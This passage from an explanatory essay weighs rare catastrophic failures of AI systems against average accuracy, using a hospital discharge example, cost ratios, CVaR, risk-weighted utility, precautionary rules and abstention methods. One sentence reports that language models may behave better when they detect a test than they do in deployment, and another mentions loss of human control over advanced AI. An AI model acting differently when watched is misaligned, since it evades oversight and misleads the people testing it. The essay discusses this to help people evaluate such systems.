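All these methods need someone to define the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next case will bring a new kind of failure. It builds on the Good-Turing estimate from 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. For example, if 10,000 test cases revealed 12 kinds of failure that each occurred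 once, the chance of a new kind on the next case would be about 12 in 10,000.

The new method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit remains valid however often the tester checks it. An ordinary 95% limit isn't valid under repeated checking, because a hospital that checks after every 1,000 patients and stops at the first good result has many chances to get that result by luck. Li and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value. The gambler wins a little on each case that brings nothing new and loses more on each case that does, so large winnings are evidence that the chance is below that value. On records of real coding assistants, the method gave tighter limits than the older estimate.

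The method cannot give a tighter bound than the rule of three, since a system with a failure rate of 3/n still has a 5% chance of showing no failures in n cases. It also counts every new kind of failure equally, regardless of severity. A hospital could learn that only 1 patient in 1,000 will reveal a new kind of mistake and still not know whether that mistake would lead to a needless blood test or a death.

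### Shifts, hidden groups and repeated errors

A system's failure rate depends on the cases it receives. Suppose a system fails catastrophically for 50 in 100,000 patients over 85 and 5 in 100,000 younger patients. If 10% of the test patients are over 85, the test will give a rate of 9.5 per 100,000. At a hospital where 30% are over 85, the true rate will be 18.5 per 100,000. Testers can correct for a known difference by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of patients in actual use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends. This doesn't work if nobody recorded the difference or if a group is missing from the test.

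Even a small shift can matter a great deal for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of cases that look almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest kind, the squared error of the untrained forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Kaur mentions a further problem with language models, which may behave better when they detect a test than they do in use. A larger test of the same sort would not reveal this.

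Hidden groups, such as the fracture detector's abnormal hips, are even harder to test when the failures are rare. About 1 person in 5,000 has Marfan syndrome, an inherited condition that weakens the aorta. A test on 10,000 patients would include about two of them, probably neither with a tearing aorta, so the system could miss every such emergency without changing its test result. In the password game, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If their scores were unrelated to those of the common prompts, no forecast based on the common prompts could have predicted them.

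If the hospital can name a group, it can test that group separately, but the rule of three then applies to each group. If a group has 200 patients and no failures, the hospital can rule out only failure rates above 1.5%.

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are independent. If the 10,000 records came from 2,500 patients with four visits each, and the system always repeated its mistakes on the same patient, the test would contain only 2,500 independent cases. Finding no failures would then give an upper bound of 120 per 100,000 on the failure rate, instead of 30.

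The same kind of repetition makes failures worse once a system is in use. If a doctor wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may come back and see another doctor, but the same software will probably give the same answer to the same record. Suppose 100 hospitals each use the system for 50,000 decisions a year, and it fails on a rare combination of symptoms that 1 patient in 100,000 has. It will fail 50 times a year, but each hospital will see only one case every two years and may well attribute it to bad luck. If the hospitals pooled their reports, they could notice the pattern within months and have the fault corrected everywhere.

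Adding a second system helps less than it would if the two systems failed independently, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose the opaque system misses 40% of dangerous cases and the interpretable model misses 10%. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same 4%. Now suppose half the dangerous cases are easy and half are hard. The opaque system misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the interpretable model misses none of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Their averages are still 40% and 10%, but even if their failures are independent within each group, they both miss the same 7% of dangerous cases. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why programs that separate teams wrote for the same task tend to fail together. In the experiments they cite, using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have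 if the versions had failed independently.

### What inspecting an interpretable model adds

Reading an interpretable model can expose faults such as the asthma rule, and it can also prove what no number of test cases could, namely that the model's output stays within certain limits even for patients who were never tested. In the earlier additive model, the starting value was −4 and very low blood pressure added 1.5. Suppose the other curves together can never subtract more than 1. Every patient with very low blood pressure then has a total of at least −3.5, or a risk of at least 2.9%. If the hospital sends home only patients whose predicted risk is below 2%, no patient with blood pressure that low can qualify, whatever else is in the record.

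But the proof covers only what is in the record. A nurse may have typed the wrong reading, and a patient with a tearing aorta may have normal blood pressure. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that a mathematical proof about software applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so it can miss ways that description differs from the real world. The curves also can't show how often a dangerous combination of symptoms occurs, or whether the model gives it enough weight.

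It is hard to say how many test cases an inspection should count for. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, confidence in a design can have the same effect as a period of testing without failures. If reading the curves counted as 50,000 cases without a failure, the hospital would need only 10,000 real ones to reach 60,000, but nobody knows how to justify the 50,000. Littlewood and Strigini think simple designs do deserve more confidence, but they want statistics on many similar programs before anyone trusts a design because it looks simple. By their formula, if experts had approved eight earlier models and all eight had turned out to be safe enough, the ninth would have only a 90% chance of being safe enough too.

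In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that experts are rarely certain of such judgments and that a safety claim should account for their doubt formally. Suppose the hospital's experts are 90% sure that the interpretable model fails catastrophically 5 times in 100,000, but fear that if they are wrong, it misses all 50 dangerous cases. The hospital should then expect 9.5 failures per 100,000, almost twice the experts' figure. If the opaque system's rate really is 20 per 100,000, the interpretable model is still safer unless the experts' doubt is greater than one in three.

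## Weighing rare catastrophes against average accuracy

Suppose the hospital's best estimates match the original example. Per 100,000 decisions, the opaque system makes 4,000 ordinary errors and has 20 catastrophic failures, while the interpretable model makes 6,000 ordinary errors and has 5 catastrophic failures. The hospital can't choose between them until it decides how many ordinary errors are as bad as one catastrophic failure.

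Let the harm of an ordinary error be 1 and the harm of a catastrophic failure be K. A system's *expected loss* is its average harm per decision: the probability of each kind of mistake times its harm, added together. Over 100,000 decisions, this comes to 4,000 + 20K for the opaque system and 6,000 + 5K for the interpretable model. The two systems are level when

4,000 + 20K = 6,000 + 5K

which gives 15K = 2,000, or K ≈ 133. This value is the *break-even cost ratio*. If K is lower, the opaque system does less harm, and if K is higher, the interpretable model does.

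| K | Opaque system: harm per 100,000 decisions | Interpretable model: harm per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,020 | 6,005 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 6,250 |
| 133 | 6,660 | 6,665 |
| 500 | 14,000 | 8,500 |
| 5,000 | 104,000 | 31,000 |

Comparing the two systems by accuracy is the same as setting K to 1, because a death and an unnecessary night in hospital each count as one mistake.

A realistic K for this hospital is probably far above 133. Economists put a value on small changes in the risk of death, and Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, takes the value of one statistical life to be very roughly 100 times what a person consumes in a year. If every catastrophe were a death, K would be as low as 133 only if the average ordinary error were as bad for the patient as losing about nine months' consumption. An unnecessary night in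 hospital might be as bad as losing a week's consumption, which would make K about 5,000. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, K would still exceed 133, so the hospital should choose the interpretable model even without a special rule about catastrophes. K is lower where ordinary errors are more harmful. It is much lower for a court's system, for example, because a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous may spend months in jail before his trial.

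### Judging a system by its worst cases

Some people think that averages give too little weight to the worst cases, even when they take severity into account. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which bankers also call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives this formula for a loss L and a share α:

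CVaR(L) = the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[(L − t)₊]/α

E means the average, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. In practice, the hospital can sort 100,000 decisions from worst to best and average the harm at the top of the list.

If α is 5%, the hospital considers only the worst 5,000 decisions. For the opaque system, these are 20 catastrophes, 4,000 ordinary errors and 980 correct decisions. The interpretable model makes more than 5,000 mistakes, so its worst 5,000 decisions are 5 catastrophes and 4,995 ordinary errors, and its other 1,005 ordinary errors no longer count. The two systems are equally bad when 4,000 + 20K = 4,995 + 5K, so the break-even ratio falls to about 66.

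If α is 0.1%, only 100 decisions count. The opaque system has 20 catastrophes and 80 ordinary errors among them, and the interpretable model has 5 catastrophes and 95 ordinary errors. The break-even ratio is 1, so the interpretable model is better if a catastrophe is even slightly worse than an ordinary error.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that CVaR becomes the expected loss as α rises to 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as α falls towards zero. In the hospital's case, the break-even ratio is 1 for any α up to 4% and 133 for any α above about 6%, because a share that large includes every mistake that either system makes. A committee that puts K at 50 would therefore buy the opaque system if it looked at the worst 5% of decisions and the interpretable model if it looked at the worst 4%, on the same evidence. Someone who knew the results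 could choose α to get the answer they wanted, so the hospital should fix and justify α before the test.

Small shares are also hard to measure. In a test on 5,000 patients, the worst 0.1% is five people. Estimates of tail averages vary a lot from sample to sample, and *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) tries to reduce this variation.

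The hospital must also decide whether it means the worst decisions or the worst years. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions a year and the failures are independent. In the worst 5% of years, the opaque system would average about 30 catastrophes, compared with 20 across all years, and the interpretable model about 10, compared with 5. The difference between the systems in those years is 20, so the break-even ratio is about 100. The ratio is still about 90 for the worst 0.1% of years, compared with 1 for the worst 0.1% of decisions, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a year.

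The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks this choice of perspective matters whenever artificial agents take risks on people's behalf. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), she contrasts a designer who considers one self-driving car, treating the behaviour of all other cars as fixed, with one who asks which driving styles would be safest if every car used them. People's own attitudes don't settle which perspective is right. In her abstract for the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma points out that people tend to treat small and large risks inconsistently, and that the standard theory of rational choice does not identify which attitude they should change. A hospital that is responsible for all its patients has good reason to consider whole years of results together, which brings its choice much closer to minimizing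 expected loss.

### When the opaque system also has fewer catastrophes

If the catastrophe counts are swapped, so that the opaque system has 5 and the interpretable model has 20, the expected losses are 4,000 + 5K and 6,000 + 20K. The opaque system then has the lower expected loss however bad a catastrophe is. CVaR never favours the interpretable model either, whatever share the hospital chooses.

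In this case, the opaque system *stochastically dominates* the interpretable model: for any level of harm, patients are less likely to suffer harm that bad or worse with it than with the interpretable model. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, cites Christian Tarsney's suggestion that respect for stochastic dominance may be the only property that all reasonable theories of choice share.

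Anyone who defends an interpretable model as protection against catastrophe therefore needs evidence that it fails catastrophically less often than the opaque one. If it fails that way more often, giving more weight to catastrophes strengthens the hospital's reason to buy the opaque system.

The *maximin* rule selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It does not help here because both systems can send home a patient who dies, so it ranks them equally even if one does so more often.

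### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, gives each outcome a number for how good it is and ranks options by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It accounts for severity by giving a worse catastrophe a higher K. It is also practical for a large hospital, because the actual harm over 100,000 decisions will usually be fairly close to the expected loss. If K is 50, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model out of caution will cause about 1,250 more units of harm per 100,000 decisions, equivalent to 25 catastrophes.

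The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the theory is too strict about how people may treat risk. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, explains her view with the Allais paradox. With some amounts of money filled in, it consists of two choices:

- £1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
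- an 11% chance of £1 million, or a 10% chance of £5 million

A reasonable person might take the certain £1 million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. But if getting nothing has a value of zero, her first choice implies that 11% of the value of £1 million is more than 10% of the value of £5 million, and her second implies the opposite, so no set of values fits both choices.

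Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows both. It orders the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and starts from the value of the worst. It then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

Here u is the value of an outcome and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the person avoids risk. She would then make both of the choices above if, for example, £5 million were worth twice as much to her as £1 million.

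For one of the hospital's decisions, the outcomes are a catastrophe (−K), an ordinary error (−1) and a correct decision (0), so

REU = −K + r(chance of no catastrophe)(K − 1) + r(chance of a correct decision)

With r(p) = p², the break-even ratio falls only from 133 to 127. Catastrophic and ordinary errors are both rare, so squaring roughly doubles the weight of each and barely changes the balance between them. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which gives the most extra weight to the rarest mistakes, the ratio falls to about 7. Buchak's theory permits both functions. Easwaran extends it to functions that rise to infinity, which give the worst outcome absolute priority while still respecting stochastic dominance. For one of his examples, −log(1 − p), the ratio is about 1.3.

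Defenders of expected utility can explain some caution by pointing out that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. But Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that this cannot fully explain plausible levels of caution. Under that explanation, people who always turn down slightly favourable small bets would also have to turn down absurdly favourable large ones.

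A drawback of Buchak's theory is that it violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options give the same result whenever some event happens, that event should not affect the choice between them. Briggs describes how a bookmaker could exploit someone who violates the principle, by getting her to pay either to change her choice after hearing some news or to avoid hearing it. Buchak replies that a person can settle on a plan in advance and keep to it, which a hospital with a written policy could do.

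The harder problem for a hospital is deciding whose attitude to risk to use. The function r describes one person's attitude, but patients differ, and managers have no obvious right to impose their own risk aversion on them. People also disagree about K, but they can at least discuss it by comparing the harms.

### Absolute limits and precautionary rules

The hospital might prefer to set a limit on catastrophes instead of weighing them. For example, it could reject any system with more than 10 catastrophic failures per 100,000 decisions and buy the most accurate system that passes. That limit would exclude the opaque system whatever K is. If the limit were 25, both systems would pass, and the hospital would buy the opaque one. The result depends on the limit, which needs as much justification as K.

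Limits also produce strange results near the line. A system with 11 catastrophes and no ordinary errors would fail, while one with 9 catastrophes and 50,000 ordinary errors would pass. But a limit can be useful when people cannot agree on K. Doctors who disagree about whether K is 80 or 800 may all agree that 50 catastrophes per 100,000 decisions would be intolerable. A limit of zero would exclude the hospital's doctors as well as both of its systems, but the hospital could use a generous limit to exclude terrible systems and then choose among the rest by expected loss.

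Precautionary rules shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to take a risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger 1998 Wingspread version calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment.

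The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a strict principle would forbid them all. The hospital faces this problem because the opaque system puts more patients at risk of death, the interpretable model exposes 2,000 more to ordinary errors, and using neither leaves patients exposed to mistakes the systems would have prevented.

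In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes on three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to calculate expected loss properly and act on it, not to give catastrophes more weight than expected loss does, but the third could justify a different rule.

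Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses when maximin is the right rule to use if probabilities are missing. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chances are completely unknown, B seems wiser. Gardiner follows John Rawls, who thought maximin makes most sense when choosers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious, and could hardly accept the worst outcome.

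The hospital meets only the last condition. It knows roughly how often each system fails, and it has good reason to care about 2,000 ordinary errors. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation. He also warns that eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. However, he rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because that objection depends on people always being able to assign probabilities, and he thinks they sometimes can't.

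### When averages stop being informative

A calculation with K assumes that a catastrophe has a typical size. This is reasonable for the hospital, because each wrong discharge harms one patient. But suppose a failure can spread, and the chance that it harms at least x people is 1/√x. Half of all failures would then harm fewer than four people, but the average would depend almost entirely on the size of the largest possible failure. If no failure can harm more than 1,000 people, the average is about 62. If the maximum is a million, the average is about 2,000, and if it is 8 billion, everyone alive, the average is about 179,000. Past failures would be little help in working out which maximum is right, since only one in 1,000 would harm a million people or more.

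Such a distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme events falls slowly as they get larger. Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people estimate disaster risk from limited data. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, nobody knows exactly how spread out it is, and allowing for this doubt makes extreme outcomes more probable. His "dismal theorem" shows that, under fairly general conditions, the expected value of preventing a disaster can then grow without limit, because the probability of larger disasters shrinks more slowly than their harm grows. Capping the harm makes the expected value finite, but it then depends on a cap that nobody knows how to choose.

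Climate change was Weitzman's main example. From 22 studies, he made a very rough estimate that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause at least 10°C of warming with 5% probability and at least 20°C with 1% probability. The economist William Nordhaus criticised the argument, and Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't apply to the hospital. Weitzman says the problem disappears when people have strong reasons to believe total damage is limited, and a discharge system can't harm more patients than it assesses.

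*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes a related argument about *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the total chance is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. The paper treats the ruin of humanity as an infinite loss, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

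Taleb and colleagues' argument has two weak points. First, the chance of ruin approaches certainty only if people keep taking the risk and the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If each repetition were half as risky as the one before, the total chance would never exceed 2 in 10,000. Second, if ruin is infinitely bad, any two options that both carry some chance of it are equally bad on average, so cost-benefit analysis can't choose between them. They reply that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But someone still has to judge which new risks are real. They thought genetically modified crops needed severe limits, and Sunstein says that example now looks badly out of date.

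They also limit their principle to harm that could spread through a whole society, and accept cost-benefit analysis for local harm. A patient's death is ruin for that patient, but on their view the hospital should still weigh costs and benefits. The fat-tail arguments matter more for systems whose failures could spread. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that average performance is the wrong thing to measure when such failures, including a loss of human control over advanced AI, are possible. He wants the evidence for a safety claim to be stronger when a failure would be worse and harder to reverse, but he proposes no numerical limit because there are no reliable base rates from which to calculate one.

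### The people who bear the ordinary errors

The main objection to giving catastrophes extra weight is that the additional ordinary errors harm many more people. Choosing the interpretable model protects 15 patients and harms 2,000 others, some of them seriously, because a patient kept in hospital unnecessarily overnight can catch an infection or lose their job. If one in 133 of these errors led to a death in this way, they would cause about 15 deaths, as many as the number of people the hospital hoped to save from death or disability. Those deaths should be counted as catastrophes too, so the hospital must find out what happens to patients it keeps in as well as those it sends home.

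One reply is that death is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. He finds two more useful meanings. The first is the loss of options. If the hospital keeps a patient overnight by mistake, doctors can send her home in the morning, but they may never get another chance to treat a patient they wrongly sent away. The second is a loss that is different in kind from others, such as the extinction of a species, though Sunstein does not mean that what is lost has infinite value. The loss of options is a good reason for a high K. A difference in kind does not determine K, but it is a reason not to treat a death as just a large number of nights in hospital. A hospital that raises K because death is irreversible and also looks only at the worst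 1% of decisions may be counting the same concern twice.

Correlated harm is a stronger reason to look beyond the average. Taleb and colleagues argue that connections between the parts of a system make extreme losses more likely, as when banks that had become dependent on each other failed together in 2008. Suppose the opaque system's average of 20 catastrophes a year comes entirely from a faulty software update that happens once in 20 years and causes 400. The expected loss is the same as before, but in the worst 5% of years the opaque system causes 400 catastrophes and the interpretable model about 10. The break-even ratio for those years falls from about 100 to about 5. Whether this should change the hospital's choice depends on whether 400 deaths in one year are worse than 20 a year for 20 years. They may be worse if they overwhelm the intensive care unit or make patients afraid to come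 to hospital. But they are much easier to notice, so the hospital might switch the system off before it reached 400.

Fairness is another reason to care about more than the total. Douglas et al. (2025) emphasise in *Ethical risk for AI* that the people exposed to an AI system's risks often depend on other people's decisions about it. Each patient who dies also has a stronger complaint than any patient who spends an unnecessary night in hospital. But if every patient faces the same risks, each can make the hospital's calculation for herself. The opaque system lowers her chance of an ordinary error by 2 percentage points and raises her chance of a catastrophe by 0.015 points, so her break-even ratio is also 133.

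Fairness matters more when some patients bear more of the risk than others. Suppose all 15 additional catastrophes fall on a group of 1,000 patients with a rare condition. The opaque system raises their chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, and their break-even ratio is only about 1.3. For the other 99,000 patients, the opaque system is better at any K. If the hospital only added up the total harm at a K of 50, it would choose the opaque system and make the 1,000 patients much less safe for the convenience of everyone else. If it can identify those patients, it can use the interpretable model for them and the opaque system for the rest.

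### Reporting a range for the cost ratio

People who disagree about K may still agree about which system to buy. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for cases like this. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can approve it without a more precise estimate. The hospital could ask doctors, patients and managers for the lowest and highest values of K that they could defend, preferably before anyone knows the test results. The interpretable model is the better choice if all the answers lie between 500 and 10,000, and the opaque system is better if they all lie between 20 and 100. In either case, the hospital can leave the disagreement about K unresolved.

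If the answers range from 50 to 500, reasonable people could choose either system. The hospital's analysts should report that the opaque system is better if K is below 133 and the interpretable model is better if K is above it, rather than hide the disagreement by using the midpoint. They should leave the choice to a body accountable to patients. They should also state which harms they are comparing, because K will be higher if it covers only deaths than if it also includes permanent disabilities.

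The break-even ratio needs a range too. The hospital's accuracy test put the gap between 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points, or roughly 1,200 to 2,800 ordinary errors per 100,000 decisions. If the opaque system causes between 5 and 25 more catastrophes, the break-even ratio could be from 48 (1,200 divided by 25) to 560 (2,800 divided by 5). A K of 1,000 would favour the interpretable model across that whole range, and a K of 20 would favour the opaque system. For a K of 200, better estimates could change the answer. If the opaque system might cause no more catastrophes than the interpretable model, the range has no upper end, and the hospital should test both systems on more dangerous cases before debating K further.

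## Letting a system decline to decide

So far, both of the hospital's systems have had to give an answer for every patient. Machine-learning models normally do this even when the answer is likely to be wrong, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). A doctor who doesn't know the answer can say so and call a colleague. *Abstention*, or the reject option, similarly lets a system decline to answer and pass the case on.

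The case for abstention is that a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a patient with chest pain can safely go home. If it answers, it accepts a 30% chance of an error that could kill her, to save a senior doctor the ten minutes a second look would take. A low-confidence answer can also be worse than none, because a busy doctor who reads "safe to discharge" may not order a scan she would otherwise have ordered. The same reasoning applies to a language model that could admit it doesn't know. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* makes the point that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model errs can matter as much as its average performance.

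The argument for referral holds only if referring a case is less of a burden than the errors it prevents, and if someone is available who can decide better than the system. If a system only suggests which waiting room a patient should use, a wrong guess means a short walk, and checking each suggestion would waste a nurse's time.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) turned this comparison into a rule for machines that recognise characters, by giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, c the cost of an error and d the cost of a referral. A correct answer costs nothing, so answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and referring costs d. Answering is cheaper when

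(1 − p)c < d, which means p > 1 − d/c

If an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, d/c is 0.01 and the system should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. If an error is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If it is less than twice as bad, the threshold is below 50%, and a system choosing between two answers should never refer, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

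The system only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

The cost of a referral should include the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a review takes time worth 1% of the cost of an error, and the reviewer gets 3% of such cases wrong. Then d/c is 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the threshold falls from 99% to 96%. A hospital that ignores its doctors' mistakes will set the threshold too high and refer too many patients to them.

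The rule also changes when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as in the emergency department. Let r be the probability that a patient has a dangerous condition, and suppose a catastrophe does K = 500 times the harm of an ordinary error. Sending her home then has an expected harm of 500r, and keeping her has an expected harm of 1 − r. If a referral does 0.1 times the harm of an ordinary error, the system should send her home only when r is below 1 in 5,000 (that is, when it is at least 99.98% sure she is safe), keep her when r is above 90%, and refer her otherwise. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 15,000 similar patients without a single catastrophe to confirm that a group's risk is below 1 in 5,000.

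Chow's rule is the best possible only if the system's probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose an error is as bad as 100 referrals, and the system is right only 95% of the time when it claims 99% confidence. Each of those answers is then as bad as 5 referrals on average, so it would be better to refer the case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

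### Choosing the threshold from results

Since the probabilities are never exact, the hospital should set its threshold by testing different thresholds on past cases. For each one, it should measure *coverage*, which is the share of cases the system answers, and the error among answered cases, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other gives a coverage curve.

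*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) reports such results for a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. The system's confidence score combined how far the most likely pathway led the second with how much relevant evidence the record contained.

| Confidence required | Coverage | Correct among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
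| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A salesperson could truthfully advertise this system as 98.6% accurate, even though staff would have to handle more than 99 of every 100 cases. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain is meaningless without its coverage, the share of cases the system decides.

The hospital should choose a threshold by looking at the cases that each step adds. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the number of answers from about 300 to 800 and the number of errors from about 21 to 109. Of the 500 extra answers, 88 are wrong. That is an error rate of almost 18%, compared with under 14% for all the answers given at the new threshold. If one error is as bad as 5 referrals, the extra errors are as bad as 440 referrals, and the extra answers save 500, so the step is just worthwhile. If one error is as bad as 10 referrals, the step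 isn't worthwhile. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would add another 1,500 answers, but nearly half would be wrong, so that step wouldn't be worthwhile in either case. The hospital should then test the chosen threshold on new cases, because the threshold that looks best on one set of patients does so partly by chance.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers more accurate. Doku proves that accuracy among answered cases never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the system is on average no more accurate in each confidence band than in all the cases above that band. The hospital can check this condition by sorting past cases into bands. The condition held in all five bands of the pathway data. The hospital should also compare its system with one that refers the same number of patients at random, since random referral lowers coverage without making the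 remaining answers more accurate.

### Noise and lack of data

A system's answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Patients with identical records sometimes have different outcomes, which creates *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise, that more training data will not reduce. The system may also have been trained on too few patients like the one it is assessing. More data would help with this second kind, called *epistemic* uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection, where a case could plausibly belong to either class, and novelty rejection, where the case is unlike the training data.

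Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that the classical rule deals only with noise, because it assumes that the true probabilities are known. They propose a system that abstains only for lack of data. It keeps many models that are all plausible given the training data, and calculates its expected *regret*, the gap between its own performance and that of the best predictor anyone could build from the same inputs. When every error costs 1, the regret for a case is

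average over the models of (the model's highest probability for any answer) − the highest probability after averaging the models

The system refers the case if this exceeds a limit, δ, which represents the cost of a referral.

Suppose ten equally plausible models assess two patients. For the first, all ten give a 60% chance that she can safely go home. For the second, six models give 96% and four give 6%, which also averages 60%. Chow's rule treats the two patients alike, but their regret differs. The first patient's regret is zero because all ten models give the same uncertain forecast. For the second, knowing which model is right would remove most of the doubt, raising the average chance of a correct prediction from 60% to about 95.2%, so her regret is 35.2 percentage points.

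The distinction helps the hospital decide how to handle a referred case. A specialist who has seen many patients like the second one may know which group of models is right. For the first patient, a specialist reading the same record would be just as uncertain, and a new blood test or scan would be more useful. Abstaining only for lack of data is therefore dangerous. Franc and Paplham's system would answer for the first patient despite a 40% chance of being wrong, but her outcome is noise only relative to the current record, which a doctor can add to. The hospital should refer both patients and use the reason for the doubt to choose who sees them.

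The evidence for the method is also thin so far. Franc and Paplham tested it on simulated data from a simple curve, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. It had the lowest regret at every training set size, as theory predicts for a method designed to minimise regret. With little training data, it performed almost the same as a system that abstains based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the lack of data. Real medical systems would need to approximate these quantities, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

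### Conformal prediction and learning to defer

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. For each possible answer, the system measures how unusual the new patient would look beside past patients if that answer were correct. Suppose there are 999 past patients and the possible answers are "in danger" and "safe". If the system tests "in danger" and only 30 of the 1,000 patients, including the new one, look at least as unusual as she does, it rules that answer out because 3% is below the 5% cutoff. If it then tests "safe" and 400 look at least as unusual, it keeps that answer. The set contains only "safe", so the system gives that answer.

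With two possible answers, the set can also contain both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats both results as abstentions, because a set with both answers indicates an ambiguous case and an empty set indicates a case unlike anything in the data.

The 95% guarantee covers all the sets, so it is easy to misread as a promise about the answers. A set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If ε is the permitted error rate, the error among answered cases is therefore

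(ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer

If no set is empty and half the sets contain both answers, an ε of 5% means that 10% of the answers the system does give are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this error rate. They also show that the rate needs a further correction when a system compares new patients with a fixed group of past ones, as most practical versions do.

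The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. It fails if next year's patients differ from last year's. It is also an average over patients, so a system can meet it while making mistakes far more often on a small group.

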